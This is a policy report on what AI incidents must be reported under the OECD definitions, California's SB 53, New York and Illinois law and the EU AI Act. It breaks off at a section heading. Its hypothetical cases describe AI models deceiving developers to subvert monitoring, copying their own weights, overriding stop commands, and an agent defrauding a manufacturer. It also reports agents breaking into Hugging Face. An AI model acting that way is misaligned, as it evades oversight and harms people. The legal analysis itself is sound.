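# What counts as a reportable AI safety concern, and how to treat reports that mix safety with personal grievances

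## Reports of incidents and reports of concerns

AI systems can fail or cause harm after testing and release, and the people who build them sometimes notice a danger before anyone outside the company does. Governments and AI companies have written reporting rules for both situations. Some rules require a company to notify a public authority when something has gone wrong, and others protect workers who warn that something may go wrong. Most of these rules date from 2024 or later, and several apply only to developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of their time. Other industries had reporting systems long before that. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws lessons from nine of them in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides.

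A reporting rule has to settle who reports, what they report, to whom, by when, and what happens if they do or do not. The question here is which events and concerns qualify. The other choices affect the answer, because a legislator who sets a short deadline and a large fine has good reason to keep the list of reportable events narrow.

### Events and beliefs

Under an event-based rule, the duty to report depends on what happened, and the company's opinion of it is largely irrelevant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an association of leading AI developers, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. If someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a person came to harm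 as a result, the company would still have to report it even if a manager sincerely believed the theft was trivial.

Whether a belief-based rule applies depends on what a person believes and their grounds for believing it. Such a rule gives people a channel for raising a concern, or forbids their employer to punish them for raising it. A worker with adequate grounds is protected even if the danger turns out not to exist.

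California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has separate rules for reports of incidents and reports of concerns. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the law does not require companies to report a substantial danger to public safety as such, but does protect certain employees who report one.

Suppose an engineer on a developer's safety team finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and management plans to release it anyway. Nobody has come to harm or stolen anything, so no critical safety incident has occurred and the company owes the state no incident report. The engineer may still report this to the state's Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate if she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk.

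Conversely, a company may have to report an incident even when an employee's concern about similar incidents is not protected as a concern about catastrophic risk. Suppose that a frontier model running a laboratory robot escapes its operators' control and breaks a technician's arm. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident, so the company must report it. But an engineer who fears that a few more people will be injured this way is not warning of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. She would have to rely on a separate protection for employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law, which would help her only if the company had, for instance, failed to report the incident.

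That last protection connects the two types of rule, because an employee who wants to report an unreported incident must first judge whether the event was an incident. A vague definition therefore weakens the employee's position as well as the company's duty. Event-based rules also depend on belief, which can determine when the reporting deadline starts to run. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer in Illinois has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred. The company's belief is about a past event, whereas the engineer with the pathogen result has a belief about something that may never happen.

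Companies also depend on people to find out that an event has happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.

The main regimes are these:

- California's SB 53 combines a duty to report critical safety incidents with protection for employees who warn of catastrophic risks.
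- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident with a shorter deadline.
- Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026 that adds independent audits to incident reporting.
- The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarise it, commits its signatories both to report serious incidents and not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks.
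- The EU Whistleblowing Directive gives workers with contracts under EU law an enforceable protection against retaliation.
- China requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, and South Korea has a reporting mandate of its own.
- AI companies have internal policies on the concerns their staff may raise.

### The basic vocabulary

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system suggests drug doses and sometimes misreads the units for small children. That flaw is a *hazard*, a condition that could plausibly lead to harm. One night the system suggests ten times the right dose, and a nurse notices before giving it. This is an *event* because it happened at a particular time and place, and a *near miss* because it could have caused harm but did not. A week later the same error goes unnoticed and a child falls ill. That event is at least a candidate for an *incident*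 under every definition in use. The word has no fixed meaning, so whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition being used.

An engineer at the supplier reads the logs and comes to believe that the same thing will happen in other hospitals. Her belief is a *safety concern*. Unlike a hazard, which is a fact about the system, a concern is a person's view of the facts and may be mistaken. When she raises it, her manager takes her off the project, and she objects to how he treated her. Her objection is a *grievance*. If she then writes one email to the compliance office about both the doses and the manager, that email is a *mixed report*.

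Sources differ on what counts as a "hazard" and what counts as an "incident". Wei and Heim use "hazard" only for the condition of the system. Once the system comes into contact with the outside world, the hazard becomes a "situation", and then either a near miss or a harm event. They count near misses as incidents, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions other drafters most often start from, counts them as hazards.

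*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security reports therefore need more information about the attacker.

### The OECD definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, published the OECD's definitions in May 2024 after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

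- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined in the same way, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident instead of leading to one of these harms. Perset and Aranda called the definitions drafts. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept them without substantive changes, and they remain the OECD's current text.

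The four harms are broader than they may seem. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Developing an AI system can cause an incident, as can using it, so a company that trains a model on protected works may cause one before it releases anything. The definition of a hazard is broader still, as it covers any AI-related risk that could lead to an incident.

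Serious AI incidents and AI disasters rank above ordinary incidents, but Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means. The definitions do not require anyone to report anything. The 2025 framework is meant to complement national reporting rules, and countries can still choose which incidents and hazards they address.

The OECD applies the definitions in a public monitor of news stories. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day, classifying around ten as incidents or hazards and the rest as unrelated. The software then adjusts each event's label to match the majority of the articles about it. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. This is a sensible way to handle press reports, but it means that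 the line between actual and potential harm can depend on how journalists wrote the story.

### Is there an agreed definition?

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions still fell into two groups. Some require harm to have occurred, while others also include events that could have caused it. Sidhu and colleagues looked at both laws and public collections of cases, such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and the collections tend to be broader than the laws.

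Two drafts from 2026 still differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* presented a planned international standard for the contents of an AI incident report, due in October 2027. The OECD had asked the standards bodies to turn its framework into a standard, but the working draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm" and expressly includes near misses, which the OECD's definition excludes. At the same workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) set out working definitions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under these, imminent jeopardy is enough for an attack on an AI system to count as an incident, but misuse or a malfunction counts only if the AI system has caused harm.

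| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Treatment of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes | Counts as an AI hazard |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Yes | Left out |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | In three of four categories | Left out, apart from certain deception by a model |
| AI Incident Database | No | Included |
| AIAAIC Repository | No | Included if the event becomes public |
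| ISO/IEC 25870, working draft | No | Included |
| NIST working definition, misuse or malfunction | Yes | Left out |

The most recent source, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), had contributors from Chinese and Western institutions. Like the OECD, it defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as physical injury or property loss.

Database editors and criminal investigators can use the same word differently without much trouble. The disagreement matters more when a company is subject to several laws at once, or when researchers add up cases from collections with different inclusion criteria.

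### Two ways for a definition to go wrong

A definition of an incident can exclude events that matter. An early example is the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020 to collect harms and near harms. Within two years, its editors had a backlog of "issues" that pointed to likely future harm but did not meet the criteria for an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a separate category to keep them in the database.

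Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents have similar proportions, but if they do, a reporting rule that covers only serious harm would discard most of the available evidence. Sidhu and colleagues also report the argument that some harms look insignificant individually and become severe only in aggregate.

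An unreported event mainly harms the people hurt by the next failure and other developers who could have learned from the first one. The company that decided not to report it may never be affected. Under a belief-based rule, a reporter may warn in good conscience about something outside the definition and then find that the law does not protect her.

A definition can also be too broad. The extra work falls first on the companies that write the reports and the officials who read them, especially where a person has to review each one. Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can swamp a system, and that product complaints can crowd out safety matters. If a serious report then goes unread, the public is harmed just as it would be if a narrow definition had excluded the report. Too many unfounded concerns also burden the people who must investigate them and the colleagues who are accused. The Frontier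 Model Forum adds that voluntary exchanges of safety information should be designed to avoid triggering reporting duties by accident. This is probably because a company will share less if every exchange might become an official filing.

The tolerable amount of over-collection depends on what the reports are for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises policymakers to decide what outcome they want before choosing a threshold. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for learning from reporting for accountability, and find that a single system rarely serves both purposes because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Mandatory systems generally concentrate on severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary and without penalties.

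Voluntary reporting has worked well in aviation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential scheme that has received over two million reports since 1975. When the US railways copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete hard and guard technical details, so a voluntary scheme for them may turn out more like the railways' than aviation's.

The case for a narrow mandatory definition is therefore reasonable as long as other channels cover what it leaves out. At present, those channels are often missing. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In California, protected warnings from employees fill part of the gap. But if the laboratory robot has hurt nobody yet and an engineer expects it to injure several people a year, the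 company has no incident to report, and the engineer cannot claim protection for warning of a catastrophic risk because the expected injuries would not amount to one. LawAI counts this among the law's limitations, since SB 53 does not protect people who warn only of the risk of a critical safety incident.

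## What counts as a critical safety incident in US state law

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The definition comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

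The reporting duty covers only frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so a reportable incident can happen before anyone outside the company has used it. Each developer reports incidents involving its own models. California encourages, but does not require, reports about models trained with less compute.

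An event has to fit only one of the four categories below, but it must meet every condition in that category.

| Category | Conditions | Important words left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | Someone accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a death or bodily injury results | "unauthorized", "results in", "bodily injury" |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises, and harm results | "harm", "materialization" |
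| Loss of control | There is a loss of control of a frontier model, and it causes death or bodily injury | "loss of control", "causing", "bodily injury" |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer; it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring; this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour; and the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | "deceptive techniques", "subvert", "controls or monitoring", "context of an evaluation", "demonstrates", "materially increased" |

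### Stolen weights and loss of control

Both categories depend on physical injury. One injured person is enough, and the injury does not have to be serious. The legislators wrote "serious injury" elsewhere in the act, so they probably left out "serious" here on purpose. Property damage does not count in either category, however large. It is unclear whether a psychiatric illness is a bodily injury.

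When a model's weights are stolen, it can be hard to establish that the theft caused a later injury or death. For example, thieves might copy the weights in March and sell them to a buyer who uses the model in October to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft arguably resulted in the death, but SB 53 has no rule about how many steps or months may separate the two. The developer would also have to find out that the attacker used its model, which is difficult when the stolen copy runs on somebody else's machines. The statute also does not specify who must access the weights. On a plain reading, a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee and a model that copies its own weights would all qualify.

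"Loss of control" could mean that a model resists or escapes its operators, or it could include malfunctions. If a model running a warehouse crane misreads a camera image and drops a load on a worker, but the operators could have pressed the stop button at any time, they lost control only in the broad sense that the crane wasn't doing what they wanted. The broad meaning would turn many ordinary workplace accidents into critical safety incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which sounds more active than a malfunction and so suggests the narrow meaning. But a court could infer that the legislators chose different words because they meant different things.

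SB 53's employee protections use a second, wider definition. Under it, unauthorised access to model weights counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, even if the model is not a frontier model. If thieves use stolen weights to empty bank accounts without hurting anyone, the theft is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not under the chapter that requires companies to report. The difference may be a drafting slip. It mainly affects which employees have special protection, since that depends on whether their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

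### Catastrophic risk

The other two categories rely on the term "catastrophic risk", which has a long definition of its own. A risk is catastrophic if all of the following are true:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- It is a risk that a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute materially to the harm.
- The harm is large enough: either more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion.
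- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does at least one of three things: it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

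Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries meet the threshold of more than 50 victims. The definition does not combine the number of victims with the dollar amount of damage, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity is not a loss of property, so a collapse in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

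Several of these terms could decide a case. A model might assemble instructions for a pathogen from textbook facts that no textbook combines. Whether the exclusion applies would depend on whether "information" means the separate facts or the assembled instructions. "Meaningful" human oversight is just as uncertain. A criminal who steers a model through each stage of a cyberattack is overseeing it, so even a very destructive attack may not satisfy that part of the definition. If he types one instruction and leaves for a week, the attack probably does satisfy it, but the statute doesn't address the cases in between.

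### Catastrophic harm and deception

SB 53 does not make clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialised. The natural reading is that the harm must exceed one of the two thresholds. But the act states no minimum for "harm", so a wider reading would include smaller harms that result from a catastrophic risk. If a model helps a group make a biological weapon that could kill thousands, and the police stop the release after ten people have died, the incident would count only on the wider reading. The act directs courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes, which favours the wider reading, but a company deciding whether to report has an incentive to prefer the narrower one.

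Read literally, the definition also omits catastrophes that nobody could have foreseen, because a "catastrophic risk" must be foreseeable. A court might well reject that reading after a disaster. In many such cases the developer would have to report anyway, because it had lost control of the model and people were hurt.

Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm to occur, but the model must deceive its developer, not just a customer, an outside tester or another company's security team. The deception must also be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, and someone has to judge that aim, presumably from logs of the model's reasoning and actions.

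The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", has no baseline. If the baseline is the developer's previous estimate of the risk, good evidence that a model has evaded its monitors will usually raise that estimate. If it is the actual danger the day before, the developer can argue that the model was already capable of this and the event only revealed it. The same evidence could therefore support a report on one reading but not the other, and the developer is the first to decide whether to report.

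### How the bill changed in 2025

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes an earlier version of the bill that differed from the final law in most of the parts that matter for reporting.

| | July 2025 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
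| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always an incident | An incident if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
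| Deception of the developer | No need to show increased risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Recipient of reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

Halving the required number of victims broadened the law, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, that the law was narrowed to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

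For incident reporting, the lower casualty figure probably matters much less than the new injury requirement. An AI incident with between 51 and 100 victims would be extraordinary, and a developer that had lost control of its model would have to report it after the first injury anyway. A theft of weights that hurts nobody is far more likely, and it is no longer on the list. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, had since called the narrowing a mistake.

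### Deadlines, contents and penalties

Under California law, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit confidential reports.

SB 53 does not define discovery, so it is unclear when the reporting period starts. Suppose that the laboratory robot described earlier breaks the technician's arm on a Monday. On Friday the safety team finds in the logs that the model overrode a stop command, and a month later the company's lawyers conclude that this was a loss of control. The period could start on any of those dates, and SB 53 does not specify whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. City & State (2025) described the California rule as requiring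 a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, which suggests a late start. If model weights are stolen, the theft alone does not start the period, because there is no critical safety incident until someone is hurt.

The 24-hour rule, which the Assembly committee proposed in July 2025, applies only when a developer finds out that an event that already counts as a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If thieves steal a model's weights and announce an attack for the next morning, nobody has been injured yet, so SB 53 does not require the developer to tell anyone, though it would have other good reasons to call the police. The rule mainly helps when one person has been hurt and others are still in danger, or when a model's deception is itself the source of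 the danger.

A report contains four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model.

The developer does not have to explain the cause, count the injured or describe how it has tried to prevent a recurrence. It may, but need not, file an amended report if it learns more. When it states why an incident qualifies, it also has to take a position on the vague terms above. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the mechanism as covering "potential" critical safety incidents, but the reporting duty does not use that word. A cautious company can still report a doubtful case voluntarily.

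Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

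### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition. Under the earlier RAISE Act, an event could be reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that a spokesman for the act's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, confirmed that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to follow California's law. She signed the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. City & State reported that the legislators accepted California's definitions in return for a shorter deadline and a duty to report on reasonable belief.

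Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Skadden reports that it was signed on 6 July 2026, and BillTrack50 lists its effective date as 1 January 2027. The penalties in the engrossed version of the bill match New York's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
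| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

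New York's two starting points could cause trouble because a company will normally have grounds to believe an incident occurred before it formally determines that one did. If it could wait for the determination, the reference to belief would have no effect. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the New York State Senate's statement on the original signing, supports the earlier date because it describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Illinois avoids the problem by using belief alone.

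In the hospital example, this changes when the report is due. Investigators may have strong evidence that the attacker used the stolen model, but need several more weeks to prove it. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period would already have started when they had that evidence, whereas a developer in California could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. The major developers will probably work to the 72-hour deadline from January 2027, because an event that qualifies in one state qualifies in the others. New York's act applies to any frontier model that is developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the injury happens.

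The shared definition will not be easy to update. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not those of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". New York's new office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, such as information after an incident, but the act doesn't expressly allow it to change the definition of an incident. Counsel Stack's May 2026 copy of California's reporting section still had the original wording. In August, OpenAI was asking for the law to be amended, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

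### Three invented events

If an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model and offers them for sale, and the developer notices the next day, before anyone has been hurt, the developer owes no incident report in any of the three states. The weights and loss-of-control categories both require that someone was hurt, so neither applies, even if a court would call the theft a loss of control. There has also been no catastrophic harm, and the model has deceived no one. Under California's July 2025 text, the developer would have had to file a report within 15 days. If a buyer later injures someone with the model, the theft becomes reportable then, perhaps long after the authorities could have done anything about the sale.

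If researchers test whether a model will disable its monitoring and lie about it, and the model does both, the result is not reportable because the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. This exclusion is sensible, since developers that had to file a report whenever a test elicited such behaviour would have a reason to run fewer tests. The state may still learn of the finding, because large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

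The result is different if the model does the same thing during an ordinary test of its programming skills. That evaluation was not designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion does not apply, and the developer has to decide whether the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A case is harder to classify if the model first deceives its testers in a deception experiment and then interferes with the company's real monitoring system. The developer could say that everything happened in the context of the evaluation, but the experiment was designed to elicit deception within the test environment, and the real monitoring system was outside it.

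Suppose an AI agent working without supervision impersonates suppliers and persuades a manufacturer to pay $900 million into the wrong accounts. The definition of catastrophic risk covers this conduct, because it would be theft by false pretense if a human had done it, but the loss is too small. If nobody is injured and the agent does not deceive the developer, the fraud is not a critical safety incident on the natural reading of the law. This would be true even if the manufacturer's shares lost another $300 million in value, because that loss does not count.

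The fraud is arguably still reportable. If the agent could foreseeably have taken $2 billion and a bank happened to stop it at $900 million, the risk was catastrophic and part of it materialized. This argument depends on the wider reading of "harm". If the same agent also defrauded a different company of $200 million, the two losses could have been added together to pass $1 billion under the July text, which covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the enacted law, the developer can argue that they were separate incidents. If a human fraudster had directed the agent throughout, even a $5 billion loss would probably not qualify, unless the agent had also evaded its developer's control.

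## What counts as a serious incident in EU law

The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident without any casualty threshold or minimum amount of computing power. Under Article 3(49), it is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these results:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
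- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- someone infringes obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Unlike California's definition, this one covers ordinary property damage and violations of rights in which nobody is physically hurt. It leaves out near misses.

Two duties rely on the definition, one in Article 73 for providers of high-risk AI systems and one in Article 55(1)(c) for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider is the company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include stand-alone software for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (listed in Annex III of the Act). They also include AI in products that already have their own EU safety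 laws, such as medical devices and toys (listed in Annex I).

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes how to interpret the definition of a serious incident for high-risk systems. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that the Commission published its draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. It also reports broad industry criticism of the Act's vague terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission had still not published a final version in July 2026.

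### Harm to health and infrastructure

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission's examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, and it advises against drawing a strict line between the two terms. Nearly any failure can therefore qualify as an incident or malfunction, and whether the provider has to report it depends on the harm that follows.

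The Commission would count harm to health as serious if it puts someone in hospital, lengthens a hospital stay or impairs part of the body, even temporarily. The technician's broken arm in the laboratory robot example would qualify. A psychological illness that keeps a person from significant daily activities would also qualify, though it is unclear whether such an illness is a "bodily injury" in California.

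A disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible, and irreversibility is much harder to establish. The Commission's examples of a serious disruption include any "disruption in social and economic activities". Its examples of an irreversible one include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct and the destruction of a power substation that would take years to replace. If an AI system blacks out a city for three days before engineers restore power with the same equipment, the blackout does not meet the irreversibility condition. It would still be a serious incident if a patient on a ventilator died because of it. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent should file an initial report within two days.

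It is unclear how often anyone will have to report under the infrastructure category. Under Article 73(9), providers of Annex III systems that already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission infers that this limit applies to AI systems used to run road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because EU laws on cybersecurity and the resilience of essential services already cover those sectors. Yet elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act even if they have already reported it under the cybersecurity law.

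As worded, Article 73(9) also depends on the provider's duties, not the sector. A software company that sells a control system to a grid operator may have no reporting duty under the other laws, in which case it would have to report a ruined substation under the AI Act.

### Harm to property and the environment

The Commission's main test for property is whether the damage leaves it unusable for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, but cost is not decisive. Suppose an AI safety component in a lift fails while movers are taking a €4,000 piano upstairs. The harm is serious if the fall destroys the piano, but probably not if the piano still plays and has only a gash, even if the gash amounts to €500 of damage, which is well above 5% of the price. The Commission would also consider the effect on people's livelihoods, so the gash might count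 as serious harm if the piano belonged to a music teacher who had to cancel a month of lessons.

The test has no minimum in euros, so under the test alone, destroying a €50 toy would be a serious incident. The Commission adds in a footnote that seriousness should generally reflect the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. This would probably exclude the toy, but it sets no threshold for providers to apply.

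The test is also harder to apply to financial losses than to damaged objects. The $900 million fraud in the previous section made no object unusable, and the draft leaves unclear whether a purely financial loss is harm to property. The OECD's framework counts financial loss, and the Commission wants to align with that framework where possible.

For environmental harm, the Commission borrows criteria from EU directives on environmental liability and crime: the original condition of the environment, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. It gives no figures. The draft also does not explain when a provider would have to report harm that builds up gradually, for example if a system releases slightly too much of a chemical into a river every day and might cause serious harm over a year, though no single release is serious.

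### Infringements of fundamental rights

The rights category is the only one of the four without the word "serious". Read literally, it could make a single discriminatory rejection of a job applicant reportable. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is worded almost identically but requires a serious violation of human rights or a serious breach of the law.

The European Commission proposes to read the missing condition into the law, so that a provider would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". It argues that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that they do not need to act on. Its examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring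 system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or have names from a certain region.

The Commission's reading would make the duty manageable, but guidance cannot change the wording of the Act, and a court might not accept that reading. The legislators put "serious" in the other three categories and left it out of this one, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

The large-scale condition is also hard to apply when a provider has to decide whether to report. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, so the person is refused a loan. Under the Commission's reading, this refusal would be reportable only if the same error affected many people. The provider will often have only one complaint at first, and it has little reason to investigate thoroughly if it prefers not to report. Without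 investigating, it cannot know how many other people were affected.

### Direct and indirect causes

Under the Commission's proposed "but for" test, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. This applies even when a human makes a decision in between. For example, recruitment software may discard qualified candidates because of their gender, leaving the employer to consider only the remaining applications. The software has then indirectly caused the discrimination, even though the employer makes the final choice.

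On its own, this test would cover even distant consequences of a system's error. If a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, and she later loses her job through illness and then her home, she might have avoided all of this had the system been right. The Commission therefore limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes harm caused by unexpected use or unexpected user errors.

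The hard cases are errors that users make all the time. A provider's manual might tell doctors to check every scan themselves, and a busy doctor might not do it. The provider can argue that the doctor used the system wrongly. The authority can reply that busy doctors are known to skip such checks, so the misuse was foreseeable. The authority's argument seems stronger the more the system is sold as a way to save doctors time, but the provider is the first to decide whether to report.

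Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system and one failure. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. The existing test could meet part of this objection, because two systems can both be necessary for the same harm. But the test fails when many systems contribute and no single one is necessary. If fifty programs together push a price up and forty-nine would have had the same effect, then under the test none of them caused the increase.

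### Does Article 73 apply yet?

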